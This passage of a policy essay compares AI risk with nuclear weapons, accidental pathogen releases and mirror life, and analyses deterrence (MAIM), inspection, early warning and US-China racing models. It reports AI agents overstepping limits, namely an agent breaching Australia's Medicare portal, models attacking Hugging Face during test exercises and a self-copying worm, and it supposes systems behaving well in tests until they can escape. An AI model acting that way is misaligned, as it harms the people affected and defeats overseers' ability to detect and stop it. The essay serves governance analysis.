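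A similar duty for AI would help with the problem Australia had in 2026, when OpenAI took 83 days to report the Medicare breach. But Sweden could detect the fallout itself, whereas Australia might never have noticed the agent. Requiring a developer's country to give warning helps only if the developer knows that something has gone wrong. The convention also contains no penalties and does not tell countries how to run their reactors.

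Chernobyl was a regional disaster, so it does not show that an accident can be a global catastrophe. It supports the first half of premise 2 better than the second. Radioactivity fades, and workers could enclose the ruined reactor because it stayed in place. An AI system that copies itself would spread more like a disease than like fallout.

### Why threats do not stop accidents

Nuclear deterrence discourages attacks by threatening retaliation, so it depends on governments that fear retaliation and can order their forces not to attack. An AI system that nobody controls has no cities to threaten, and retaliating against the country where it was built would punish people who could no longer stop it.

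Governments could still threaten developers, or the states that host them, to try to make them more careful. This might work on a developer that knows it is taking a large risk. It would have less effect on one that wrongly believes its system is safe, since that developer doesn't expect the threat to apply to it. Developers and their governments already have a strong reason to avoid a catastrophe, because they would suffer from it too. The Soviet Union also had a strong reason to avoid a nuclear accident on its territory, but this didn't prevent Chernobyl, and it bore most of the damage.

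The Cold War is also an uncertain guide to how AI rivals would behave. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) points out that some nuclear agreements depended partly on both sides accepting rough equality and mutual vulnerability. A country that expects its lead in AI to become a lasting monopoly may see no reason to accept either.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes applying deterrence before a dangerous AI system exists. It argues that great powers would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, because the rival might use it to dominate them, or lose control of it and destroy everyone. The expectation of sabotage should discourage countries from starting such a project. The proposal's name, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), recalls mutual assured destruction, the Cold War expectation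 that a nuclear attack would ruin both sides.

The attacks would escalate in steps, from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to tell one another what would trigger each step, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They also want to keep large numbers of chips away from rogue regimes and extremists.

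If the scheme worked, premise 3 would be false for some countries, because a state could use sabotage to stop the danger at its source without anyone's consent. But only a few states could threaten the United States or China in this way. Australia could not, so its safety would depend on how well the great powers threatened each other.

#### Detection

A state that wants to sabotage dangerous projects first has to find them. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that counting chips and data centres reveals too little, because progress also comes from better algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed this in January 2025, when it surprised senior officials in Washington with a model that had cost much less to build than the leading American ones. Spies could miss such a breakthrough, or mistake an ordinary cloud-computing project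 for an attempt to build superintelligence.

False alarms can be common even when intelligence is good. Suppose that 50 of a rival's 1,000 AI projects are dangerous, and that spies flag 90% of the dangerous projects but also 10% of the harmless ones. They will flag 45 dangerous projects and 95 harmless ones, so about two in three alarms will be false.

Misalignment makes detection harder still. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a trigger for sabotage, according to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's analysis *Refining MAIM* (2025). The July attack on Hugging Face came from models doing test exercises, so a government watching for automated research would probably have missed it. OpenAI itself didn't notice the attack while it was happening, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually know less than the developer.

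#### Whether sabotage would stop a project

MIRI doubts that sabotage would do more than delay a determined state. If somebody tampers with a model, its developer can go back to a saved version. Even Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China sabotage each other's projects, but both keep making progress.

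Cutting off the electricity may not work either. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, found that American authorities could not quickly and lawfully cut power to an escaped system even within the United States. A foreign attacker would not need a court order, but it would still have to find the machines running the system. In two recent cases, backup power also kept data centres running after they lost grid power.

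Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja (2025) answer the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that the data centres used for leading AI are too large and hot to hide underground easily, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. In their view, MAIM only has to delay superintelligence long enough for countries to set up a more reliable system of inspections.

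#### Escalation

Delay may be too weak a threat. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, observe that a country which stops its project loses about as much as one whose project gets sabotaged. Suppose success would be worth B to a government, an attack would stop its project with probability s, and a successful attack would cost it a further C. A government that weighs gains and losses in this way will be deterred only if

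s × C > (1 − s) × B

C must be more than a quarter of B if attacks succeed 80% of the time, and more than twice B if they succeed 30% of the time. The less reliable the sabotage, the more additional damage the attacker must threaten. MIRI makes the same point without the formula, arguing that attackers would probably have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would make a wider war more likely.

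*Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that MAIM can work only if leaders already share the beliefs behind it. A government that didn't expect superintelligence soon might regard an attack on its data centres as plain aggression. Nuclear powers could then fight over a project that one of them thought was harmless.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fear of a rival's superintelligence would create these dangers anyway, and that agreed steps are safer than improvised attacks. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact limits. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattack would lead it to use nuclear weapons, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. This is a good answer to the charge that MAIM creates the risk of war, but it gives no reason to think that a government could recognise a misaligned system in another country in time. And once copies of the system had escaped,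 bombing the data centre where it was built would not destroy them.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw a different lesson from the Cold War. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they want the United States to become resilient enough that a rival's breakthrough would not be decisive. That could reduce the temptation to race or attack first, giving developers more time for safety work, though it would reduce the risk of misalignment only indirectly.

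### What nuclear institutions could inspect

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with the first and most ambitious plan for controlling nuclear technology. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, beginning with uranium mines, and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and insisted on keeping its veto. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

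Later efforts were less ambitious. The IAEA began work in 1957 to promote peaceful nuclear technology and check that countries do not divert it to weapons. The number of nuclear-armed states still seemed likely to grow quickly. In a document quoted in Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara thought eight more countries might acquire the bomb by 1973. At most four of the countries he named have ever had it, and one of them, South Africa, later gave it up.

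The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is part of the reason. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections, and in return kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology. The five recognised nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea withdrew.

IAEA inspectors can do their work because nobody can make a nuclear weapon without special materials. Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, explain that these materials have measurable signatures, so that inspectors can discover secret work from tiny traces. Inspectors can also do accounts. For each period they compare what a facility should have with what it has:

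missing material = (opening stock + deliveries) − (shipments + closing stock)

The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which a country might make one bomb. A larger discrepancy in a country's plutonium records needs an explanation.

The same accounts would not reveal the theft of an AI model, because copying the weights leaves the original in place. Inspectors could count chips instead, but the same chips can be used by a hospital or for a dangerous training run. Klyman and Piliero stress that nuclear energy has a clearer boundary between civilian and military use, because a country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel.

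Even nuclear inspection has left room for doubt. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also spy. As Daley recounts, both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

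Afina and Lewis call the IAEA's record extraordinarily successful, apart from Iraq in the late 1980s, and say that only North Korea continued after inspectors found violations. They wrote in 2023 that the agency had so far helped to prevent Iran from getting nuclear weapons. In 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Inspections had not satisfied either country, even though nuclear materials are much easier to track than AI.

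### Which objections count against the danger

Many objections to the nuclear comparison show only that nuclear institutions would not work for AI, not that AI is less dangerous than nuclear weapons.

| Objection | Does it make AI less dangerous? | Does it count against copying nuclear institutions? |
|---|---|---|
| AI is general-purpose | No, because a fault can do harm in more places | Yes, because strict controls would block many ordinary uses |
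| Many organisations build it | No, because there are more chances of an accident | Yes, because inspectors have more places to visit |
| Most of them are private | No | Partly, though governments also regulate private nuclear power companies |
| Models are hard to count and contain | No, because recall becomes harder | Yes |
| Its military value grows gradually | Partly, because smaller accidents may give warning | Yes, because there is no obvious point at which to draw a line |
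| No disaster has proved the danger | Yes | Partly, because governments have less reason to accept intrusive controls |

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) raises several of these objections, arguing that AI is "not a weapon at all", that it needs no material as easy to withhold as plutonium, and that even tight export controls have not prevented chip smuggling. All this may be true, but a technology can harm other countries without being a weapon, as the Chernobyl reactor did. Some of the objections also strengthen the argument for international cooperation. According to Klyman and Piliero, companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two, and every additional developer that neglects precautions adds to the risk for everyone else.

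The objection that AI's value grows gradually deserves more weight. AI Frontiers contrasts this with nuclear weapons, since even one crude bomb changes a country's position. If AI improves in small steps, misaligned systems may cause minor accidents before they can cause major ones, and developers can learn from the minor ones. The incidents of 2026 fit this pattern. But AI Frontiers accepts that a breakthrough to superintelligence might bring a sudden change. There might then be little further warning.

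Afina and Lewis challenge the comparison of danger most directly. They argue that governments had seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 before they agreed on any controls, whereas in 2023 there was "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI. The attack on Hugging Face and the copying experiments have since provided evidence for several steps towards such a catastrophe. Nobody has observed the last steps, so the scale of the danger is still a forecast.

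## How far AI resembles biological weapons and dangerous pathogens

Dangerous pathogens fit premises 1 and 2 better than nuclear weapons do. A nuclear explosion is over quickly, but an infectious disease can continue as long as there are people to infect. One release can be enough, because the pathogen multiplies in its victims. Travellers carry it across borders, sometimes before they know they are ill, and it can infect the people who made it as easily as anyone else.

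The relevant comparison for a misaligned AI system is with accidental releases of pathogens. AI may also lower the barriers to harmful biological experiments, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns, but that would be misuse rather than misalignment.

### Anthrax and influenza

Influenza spreads easily from person to person, but not every biological agent does. Anthrax spores can kill people who breathe them in, but patients do not normally infect others. Two outbreaks in the late 1970s show how much this difference matters.

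On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026), workers had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent without replacing it, and the machines ran for several hours. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated the hospital records.

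Independent scientists could not investigate in the city until 1992. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, reconstructed the outbreak from interviews with families, gravestones, autopsy notes and a list of the dead that the Russian government had used to pay compensation. They worked out where 66 patients had probably been during the day in early April. Sixty had been in a narrow strip about 4 kilometres long, running from the laboratory to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away.

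The strip also revealed the date. Five victims who lived and worked outside it had attended military classes inside it, starting on 2 April. Between the start of those classes and the first illnesses, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April.

Meselson and colleagues documented 66 deaths and 11 survivors, though witnesses have claimed about 105 deaths. The escaped spores may have weighed as little as a few milligrams and probably weighed less than a gram. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of the Soviet weapons programme, told PBS Frontline that hundreds of thousands could have died if the wind had blown towards the city. That estimate looks too high, because only 1 to 2% of the workers at a ceramics factory in the strip fell ill. The same rate among all 1.2 million inhabitants would have meant 12,000 to 24,000 cases, and a narrow plume would not have reached them all.

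The influenza outbreak had begun two years earlier, in May 1977, when an H1N1 virus appeared in northeastern China. H1N1 had not circulated among people since 1957. The virus soon reached the Soviet Union and then the rest of the world. At the US Air Force Academy, 76% of the cadets fell ill within nine days.

*The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate* (Rozo and Gronvall, 2015) compared the 1977 H1N1 influenza virus with older samples and found it nearly identical to strains from around 1950. Influenza viruses normally change a good deal in 27 years, so somebody had probably kept this one in a freezer. It mostly affected people aged 26 or younger, because older people had already been exposed to related strains. It was mild, with a lower death rate than ordinary seasonal influenza, but estimates of total deaths vary widely. Nobody could withdraw the virus from circulation,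 and its descendants kept spreading for more than 30 years, until a different H1N1 strain displaced them in 2009.

How the virus got out is still in dispute. Rozo and Gronvall think a vaccine trial is more likely than a single laboratory accident, for several reasons:

- The virus turned up in three places in China at almost the same time.
- Many samples could not multiply at higher temperatures, which is typical of viruses that scientists have weakened for use in live vaccines.
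- A leading Chinese virologist, C. M. Chu, privately told an American colleague that vaccine trials had exposed several thousand military recruits to live H1N1.

Dhawan and colleagues attribute the outbreak to an accidental release during laboratory work, but also find it plausible that the virus was a vaccine strain that scientists had not weakened enough. *The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences* leaves both possibilities open. A dissenting paper, *The Modes of Evolutionary Emergence of Primal and Late Pandemic Influenza Virus*, treats a leak as only one possible explanation. The World Health Organization (WHO) ruled out a laboratory accident at the time, but relied on what Soviet and Chinese laboratories said about themselves.

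If the vaccine explanation is right, people trying to prevent a disease accidentally spread it around the world. This would be the closest biological precedent for a well-meaning developer releasing a misaligned AI system. It would only partly support premise 1, because the virus was too mild to cause a catastrophe even at that scale.

AI failures can resemble either outbreak. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was more like anthrax, because it left no copies of itself to attack other targets. A system that copies itself would be more like influenza. A faulty model that hospitals and power companies around the world relied on would be like anthrax released in many cities at once.

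### Where the comparison breaks down

A pathogen has no aims or plans. Viruses change through random copying errors, and the versions that spread best become more common. An AI agent can read about a defence and think of a way round it, as the experimental worm did when it used newly published security flaws. The agent can also pass the method to other copies of itself within seconds.

Unlike a pathogen, AI is also something people want to use. Companies compete to put it into as many places as they can, partly to save money.

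Other differences make an AI system easier to stop than a pathogen. It runs on computers, which their owners can turn off. Public health officials can ask infected people to stay at home, but they have no equivalent way to stop an infection.

Scientists can also study an AI model more freely than a deadly virus, which they cannot ethically give to a thousand people as an experiment. A developer can run exact copies of a model thousands of times in isolation, change one detail each time, and examine the weights. But only those who have the weights can do this. When Hugging Face was under attack, it did not know whose agents it was facing, so it could not have tested copies of them.

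Repairing software can also be much faster than developing a vaccine. Chinese scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers within hours. But CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 spread about as fast, so a hurried repair can also do damage.

| How AI differs from a pathogen | Effect on the danger |
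|---|---|
| It can plan and look for ways round defences | Greater |
| Its copies can share what they learn | Greater |
| People find it useful and spread it themselves | Greater |
| It needs computers that people own | Smaller, if the owners notice it and are willing to act |
| Scientists can experiment on exact copies | Smaller, if the model behaves normally in tests |
| Software repairs can take hours | Smaller, for flaws that defenders know about |
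| It cannot infect a human body | Smaller, because it needs machines or people to do physical harm |
| Many computers run identical software | Greater for attacks, but one repair can also protect them all |

For today's AI systems, the differences that reduce the danger probably matter more than those that increase it. A system that cannot hide for long will lose its computers, and defenders can repair the flaws it used. This becomes less certain as systems get better at planning, because a capable system might take over new machines before their owners react, or behave well in tests until it has a chance to escape. No pathogen can adapt its behaviour to defenders' plans in this way.

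### Why the United States gave up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. Research could continue only for defence, such as work on vaccines. Nixon extended the decision to toxins a few months later, and the country had destroyed its stocks by 1973.

Nixon's stated reason was close to premise 2. He said biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. There were also more practical reasons. The weapons take days to work, depend on the weather and could infect the attacker's own troops, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who later investigated Sverdlovsk, had also warned officials that American research could show poorer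 countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

The biological weapons Nixon gave up had little military use, which made his decision easier. A government that gave up advanced AI would lose medical research, economic growth and military advantages. A government might still give up one particularly dangerous kind of AI system if it had safer ways to get most of the same benefits.

A general may hold back a weapon for fear of infecting his own soldiers. Like nuclear deterrence, this fear does little to prevent accidents.

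### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. They must also destroy any weapons they have or convert them to peaceful use. Nearly all countries have joined.

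The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The United States had already decided to give up its own biological weapons, so it lost little by accepting a treaty it could not verify.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme. Rozo and Gronvall write that the programme employed tens of thousands of scientists. One factory, at Omutninsk, made influenza vaccine above ground while scientists in guarded underground rooms worked on plague and tularemia, another bacterial disease. The factory could produce 100 tons of each weapon a year.

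Soviet scientists apparently did not trust the Americans either. Alibekov, who moved to the United States and became Ken Alibek, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. The Soviets had no way to check it, so they could hardly tell whether the promise was honest.

The Sverdlovsk outbreak gave Western governments a reason to suspect cheating but did not prove it. Meselson at first doubted the American intelligence reports of an anthrax leak, according to files published by the National Security Archive. An American professor who had been living in the city told him he had noticed nothing unusual. Meselson's own investigation resolved the question only after the Soviet Union had ended.

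In the 1990s, governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would fail to catch cheats but might expose commercial and military secrets. Cheating is hard to detect because a laboratory needs much the same equipment to make a vaccine as to make a weapon. Inspectors would face the same difficulty with AI chips, which can be used to train both safe and dangerous systems.

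The convention bans weapons but not carelessness, so even perfect inspections would have left a gap. If a vaccine trial caused the 1977 outbreak, the scientists responsible did nothing that the convention forbids. A treaty that banned AI weapons would likewise not cover misaligned systems. The convention has still made biological weapons disreputable, and no government now openly says that it has any. But for preventing most accidents, laboratory safety rules matter more than a ban based on governments' intentions.

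### The call not to build mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists asked the world not to create mirror bacteria, which did not yet exist. Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed versions that mirror each other, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds proteins from left-handed amino acids and DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite versions throughout. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because it would have to reverse all these molecules at once, but a laboratory might be able to.

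Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, could not rule out that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans. Immune systems recognise invaders partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might respond only weakly to a mirror bacterium. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it, and many other predators might be unable to eat it. It could still grow on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed version, as common bacteria such as *E. coli* can.

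They also doubted that anyone could reliably contain a mirror bacterium. Engineers could make it depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, but evolution or human error might defeat the safeguard. Once someone had built a safe version, others could fairly easily remove its safeguards, much as users can undo the safety training of an open-weight AI model. Antibiotics made from mirror molecules might protect some people, but nobody could spread them through every forest and ocean.

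Some of the scientists had hoped to build mirror life themselves. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* reports that the signatories include recipients of a $3 million American government grant awarded in 2019 to design and build mirror cells. Most of the group was sceptical of the danger at first. The group recommended banning both research that aims to create mirror bacteria and the production of a complete mirror genome or set of proteins. They did not want new limits on research into individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines.

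The call has had some effect:

- Scientists discussed the risks at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025 and at later meetings, including one in Manchester.
- UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, according to ECOticias. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not fund work aimed at creating mirror organisms.
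- The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments from scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for stronger government action.
- In March 2026, the UN's scientific advisory board found that the ability to develop mirror life was growing and that laboratories had already built several of its basic parts, as BBC Science Focus reports.

Scientists still disagree about how to treat early research that could make mirror life easier to create. The measures so far are mostly recommendations and promises, so they will only really be tested if someone gets close to building a mirror bacterium.

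Governments can also restrict research through their own funding. In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited federal funding for the kinds of biological research the government considers most dangerous. According to Cobb's *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026), the policy replaces oversight based on a short list of pathogens with oversight based on what the research could lead to. The same approach makes sense for AI, because a list of dangerous models would soon be out of date.

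The mirror-life case shows that scientists can sometimes agree on restraint before a disaster, which partly answers Afina and Lewis's point that governments controlled nuclear weapons only after seeing what they could do. But mirror life was an unusually easy case. In a later article for Think Global Health, some of the scientists estimated that it was still 10 to 30 years away. Adamala and colleagues also judged its benefits small, because researchers can make mirror medicines without building mirror bacteria. Advanced AI already exists and earns its developers a great deal of money, so it would have little effect on them if research funders refused to support the work.

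### Early warning instead of a hotline

In *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, Y. Tony Yang (2026) calls for an early-warning system for AI risks. He thinks the emergency line that the United States and the Soviet Union set up between their leaders after the Cuban missile crisis is the wrong model for most of these risks. Yang was responding to the September 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, where the United States proposed a channel for reporting serious AI incidents. By several accounts, he writes, the channel was for the time being only an open line between two senior officials, with no permanent technical staff.

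Yang argues that most AI risk is unlike nuclear weapons, which a few states own, keep in known places and control through a chain of command. As evidence of how AI spreads, he cites OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many models. Chinese models accounted for a small minority of its traffic in February 2026 and a majority in September. In poorer regions, they accounted for about two-thirds.

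These figures show that people in many countries can come to depend on the same models within months. But a company can still withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, so the figures don't show that AI spreads like a disease. Yang's comparison fits open-weight models and escaped systems better.

Early warning may appeal to the Chinese government. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, report that Chinese authorities now list AI incidents alongside epidemics and natural disasters as possible sources of catastrophe, although preparations for an AI emergency remain underdeveloped. In 2026 Xi Jinping called for technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

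A warning system for AI would need somebody to notice the first cases. In an outbreak, sick people go to doctors, who can test them and alert the authorities. But the victim of an AI agent may notice nothing, as in the Medicare breach, so the system would also need reports from developers and cloud providers, who could share descriptions of suspicious behaviour much as laboratories share virus samples.

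Those who notice a problem may also prefer to keep it quiet. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency. Yet when South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, other countries banned travel from the region within days. An AI company that reports an incident may likewise lose customers or face lawsuits. A warning system would work better if governments and companies lost more by concealing a problem than by reporting it.

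Speed is another problem. The experimental worm multiplied about twentyfold in a week. At that rate, a one-day delay would let the number of copies grow by about half, and a two-week delay would let it grow 400-fold unless the worm ran out of targets. Weekly reports, which are common in influenza surveillance, would be much too slow.

The value of early warning also depends on whether a threat shows clear signs before it spreads. SARS infected about 8,000 people in 2003 and killed 774, but health workers stopped it within months. Patients were usually most infectious once they were clearly ill, so isolating the sick worked well. Covid-19 often spread before people had symptoms, and by the time the WHO declared an emergency on 30 January 2020, the virus had already reached many countries. An AI system that behaved normally until it had spread widely would be more like Covid-19 than SARS, and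 a warning might come too late to contain it.

A hotline between leaders would still be useful even with a good early-warning system. Suppose AI agents of unknown origin attacked a country's power grid during a political crisis. The government might suspect a rival state and prepare to retaliate. A call between leaders might prevent a war while technical staff helped to identify the agents. Yang accepts that the hotline model fits part of the problem, and it would be needed in a case like this.

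## What the argument means for competition with China

If each country's safety depends on how carefully others build AI, the United States has reason to worry about Chinese developers, and China about American ones. Some people conclude that the United States should reach superintelligence first, because they think it would be more careful than China. Others think that trying to be first would make everyone less careful.

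### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on how to control AI smarter than people. In June 2024 he made the best-known case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He agrees that superhuman AI would be very hard to control, but thinks this makes it more important for the United States to be well ahead.

Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive militarily as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced, and it destroyed over 3,000 tanks while losing 31. His reason is that automated scientists would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. The leading country might even be able to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them. A dictator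 with such power could replace soldiers and police with machines that never disobey, which would remove the threat of a coup or revolt.

He does not take an American lead for granted. In a decade, China added about as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, so it might build bigger data centres. It could also steal algorithms or finished weights from American companies, whose security he considers very poor.

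Aschenbrenner wants the leader to be able to "cash in" part of its lead to gain time for safety work. Suppose American developers discover halfway through development that they need six more months for this work. If they are two years ahead of China, they can do it and still be 18 months ahead. If they are only two months ahead, doing it would put them four months behind, so they would probably skip it.

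He calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful". He thinks Cold War arms control was stable because each side kept thousands of warheads and would have gained little by secretly building a few more. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could gain that lead through a secret project. He would rather offer China a deal once the United States is clearly going to win. China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that nobody would interfere in its affairs.

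### The case for restraint

Rendall and colleagues reply that a lead makes AI safer only if the leader is willing to give up part of it for safety. In October 2026 they wrote that the Trump administration wanted global dominance in AI but had shown little concern about alignment. The American companies' recent promise to set up safety teams and hire auditors is some evidence of concern, but it doesn't include giving up part of a lead.

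The lead may also be too short to survive a delay. If a Chinese company could catch up in about six months, as Scher and colleagues estimate, the delay in the example above would use up the whole lead. A longer lead would be hard to keep. *Against racing to AGI*, which shares two authors with the October paper, points out that a rival can steal weights or train its own model on the leader's outputs. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* also says that neither country is likely to stay far enough ahead to spread its values unchallenged.

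Another problem with Aschenbrenner's plan is that if superintelligence would be as decisive as he says, China has a strong reason to attack or sabotage the American project before it succeeds. Rendall and colleagues think he assumes that China would wait, and would then give in to pressure or be overthrown with acceptable losses. They add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator inside the United States.

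Their main objection is that racing itself makes loss of control more likely. It takes time and money away from safety research, encourages secrecy, and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. Much safety research also consists of tests for when a developer should stop, and these are of little use if the developer can't stop without falling behind. In an example from *Against racing to AGI*, racing doubles the speed of development, so researchers have only half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

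Supporters of racing can answer that researchers need advanced models to learn how to align them, and that these models can help with the research. This is a good reason not to stop AI development altogether, but it is also a reason to spend longer with each generation of models, which a race makes difficult.

The case for restraint is weakest if China would race regardless of what the United States did. *Against racing to AGI* treats that situation as unrealistic and so takes no position on it. It argues that American restraint would make a Chinese race less likely, while an American race could provoke one. Whether this is right depends partly on what each country stands to gain and lose.

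### How a race wears down safety

Both sides assume that competition leads developers to take risks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to work out how large this effect could be. In the model, each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI. That AI is safe with probability s, using the winning team's s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

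A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anybody is, including itself. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more to it than letting an equally careful rival win, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added a risk of ε for nothing, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

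s = μ / (en)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ = 1, for this case and for two others that Armstrong and colleagues solve.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
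| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity and more teams both raise the danger here. (There is an exception when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own. The winner of a large field is then likely to be very capable, and very capable teams take fewer risks.) More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know least about one another. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows:

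s = Δ / e

where Δ is its lead over the second team. This formula gives some support to both sides of the debate. A larger lead makes the winner safer, as Aschenbrenner hopes, but greater hostility makes it less safe, as Rendall and colleagues fear.

The result about information concerns what teams know about each other's capabilities, not what they know about making AI safe, so it isn't an argument for secrecy in general. A team could reduce the danger by publishing a better alignment method without telling its rivals how far ahead it was.

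### When holding back pays

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose how careful to be but not whether to compete. A simpler game shows when a country would do better to stay out of the race. Two states each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0. If only one races, it gains V and its rival loses L. If both race, each is equally likely to gain V or lose L. A catastrophe reduces each state's payoff by C, and it happens with probability p if one state races and q if both do.

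Racing is the best reply to a rival that holds back if

V > pC

and the best reply to a rival that races if

(V + L)/2 > (q − p)C

The second condition leaves out most of the danger, because a state can't avoid the risk p that its rival is already creating. The state only has to compare its chance of winning with the extra risk from joining the race. The table uses V = L = 10 and C = 100, so a catastrophe is ten times as bad as losing the race.

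| Risk if one races (p) | Risk if both race (q) | Lone racer gets | Its rival gets | Each gets if both race | What the states do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 5 | −15 | −10 | Both race |
| 12% | 18% | −2 | −22 | −18 | Each holds back only if it expects the other to |
| 12% | 25% | −2 | −22 | −25 | Both hold back |

At risks of 5% and 10%, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Trust alone would not help, because a state certain that its rival would not race would still gain 5 by racing.

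At 12% and 18%, racing alone now has a negative expected value, so neither state wants to start a race, but each would still join one that the other had begun. In this case, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same. Trust can therefore be enough to prevent a race, but two governments that both fear a catastrophe could still race just because each doubted that the other would hold back.

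At 12% and 25%, a second racer adds so much danger that a state does better to stay out even if its rival races. It would lose 22 by staying out and 25 by racing. This is hard for leaders to accept, because it means letting a rival win.

The remaining possibility is that each state wants to race alone but would rather give way than race together, as when p is 5% and q is 20%. Each may then try to look determined to race, hoping that the other will back down, and both may end up racing.

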